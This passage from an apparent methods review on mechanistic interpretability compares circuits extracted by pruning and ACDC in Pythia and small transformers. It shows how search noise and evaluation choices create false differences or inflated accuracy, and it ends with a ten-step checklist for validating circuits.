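Sheng and Fu also report that the models whose accuracy on combined problems improved most had the largest share of bridge nodes. But they compared only two groups of models, and the group that improved more had the smaller share (16 per cent against 34). They describe the relationship as a pattern rather than a measured effect, which seems right.

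There are two reasons for caution in applying this study to weight-sparse circuits. First, the graphs are too large for anyone to read node by node. The pruning graphs average about 42,000 nodes at the main target loss. Second, the models are narrow. One group of models reached about 96 per cent accuracy on problems in the usual format but less than 1 per cent when the researchers changed the irrelevant premises.

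### Different circuits, same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that apparent differences between circuits can come from the method, as the Lean study shows for apparent similarity. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from one of four bands, based on how common they are in the training data, or from all four together. With the automated edge search ACDC, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three for each model and kind of input. The nodes in these circuits are whole heads and MLPs.

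Circuits for rare and common tokens had somewhat different edges, but this does not show that the model handles rare tokens by a special mechanism. When added to a core shared by all frequency bands, the edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five kinds of input gave nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

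Much of the difference came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Each circuit still worked about equally well on the test prompts made for the others. This is probably because the model has several routes that can do the same job, and ACDC, which removes one edge at a time, keeps whichever is left.

To check whether the same tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Direct ablation in six models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for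 repeated searches on the same rule.

A circuit's measured performance also depends on how it is tested. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. Tested this way, the core shared by all inputs had an accuracy between 0.51 and 0.99. With only the selected connections kept, its accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. In one model the difference was 85 percentage points.

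The node masks of Gao and colleagues are stricter than the looser of these tests because they also freeze every receiver outside the circuit, but they cannot separate the routes between the remaining nodes.

The results held up in a smaller test on subject–verb agreement, where the edges specific to one token-frequency band transferred 94 to 99 per cent as well to other bands. The results cover only one family of models and one kind of variation, token frequency. In the replication, by contrast, circuits found with the same prompts and settings reached the same target loss but behaved differently on new prompts. So neither a low loss nor a different list of nodes shows whether two circuits describe the same mechanism, and the analyst has to test both circuits on inputs where they might behave differently.

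### Checks in the order an analyst could run them

1. Before pruning, record the type of nodes, the replacement value and the target loss, then try at least one other setting of each. This catches conclusions that depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the ranking of training methods that changed with the target loss.
2. Prune the same model for a nonsense task on the same prompts. If that circuit is nearly as small as the real one, the search can produce circuits that the model does not use.
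3. Keep the whole model's normalisation scales while pruning. Otherwise a few nodes with a faint signal can pass for a complete circuit.
4. Repeat the pruning with several random seeds and fresh prompts, and keep the nodes that recur. One run cannot distinguish a stable part of the circuit from an accident of the search.
5. Compare every node's activations, and every head's attention pattern, in the pruned and whole models. This reveals nodes that have changed their meaning and heads that have lost their queries and keys.
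6. Write prompts on which rival rules give different answers, and compare the circuit with the whole model's answers, including its mistakes. A circuit that follows the wrong rule can look perfect on the original prompts.
7. Switch random subsets of the removed nodes back on, and then subsets chosen by an adversary. The answer will change if the circuit works only because the removed nodes cancel one another.
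8. Exchange values that the explanation treats as equivalent. A label that is too coarse will fail, as "depth" does for the channel that stores an average.
9. Where the size of the model allows it, cut the individual connections that the circuit leaves out. Node tests can give a circuit credit for routes that are not part of the explanation.
10. Before claiming that two circuits are the same or different, run each on the other's inputs and compare their overlap with a random baseline, breaking ties at random. This guards against both the false match between attention heads in the Lean study and the false specialisation by token frequency in the Pythia models.
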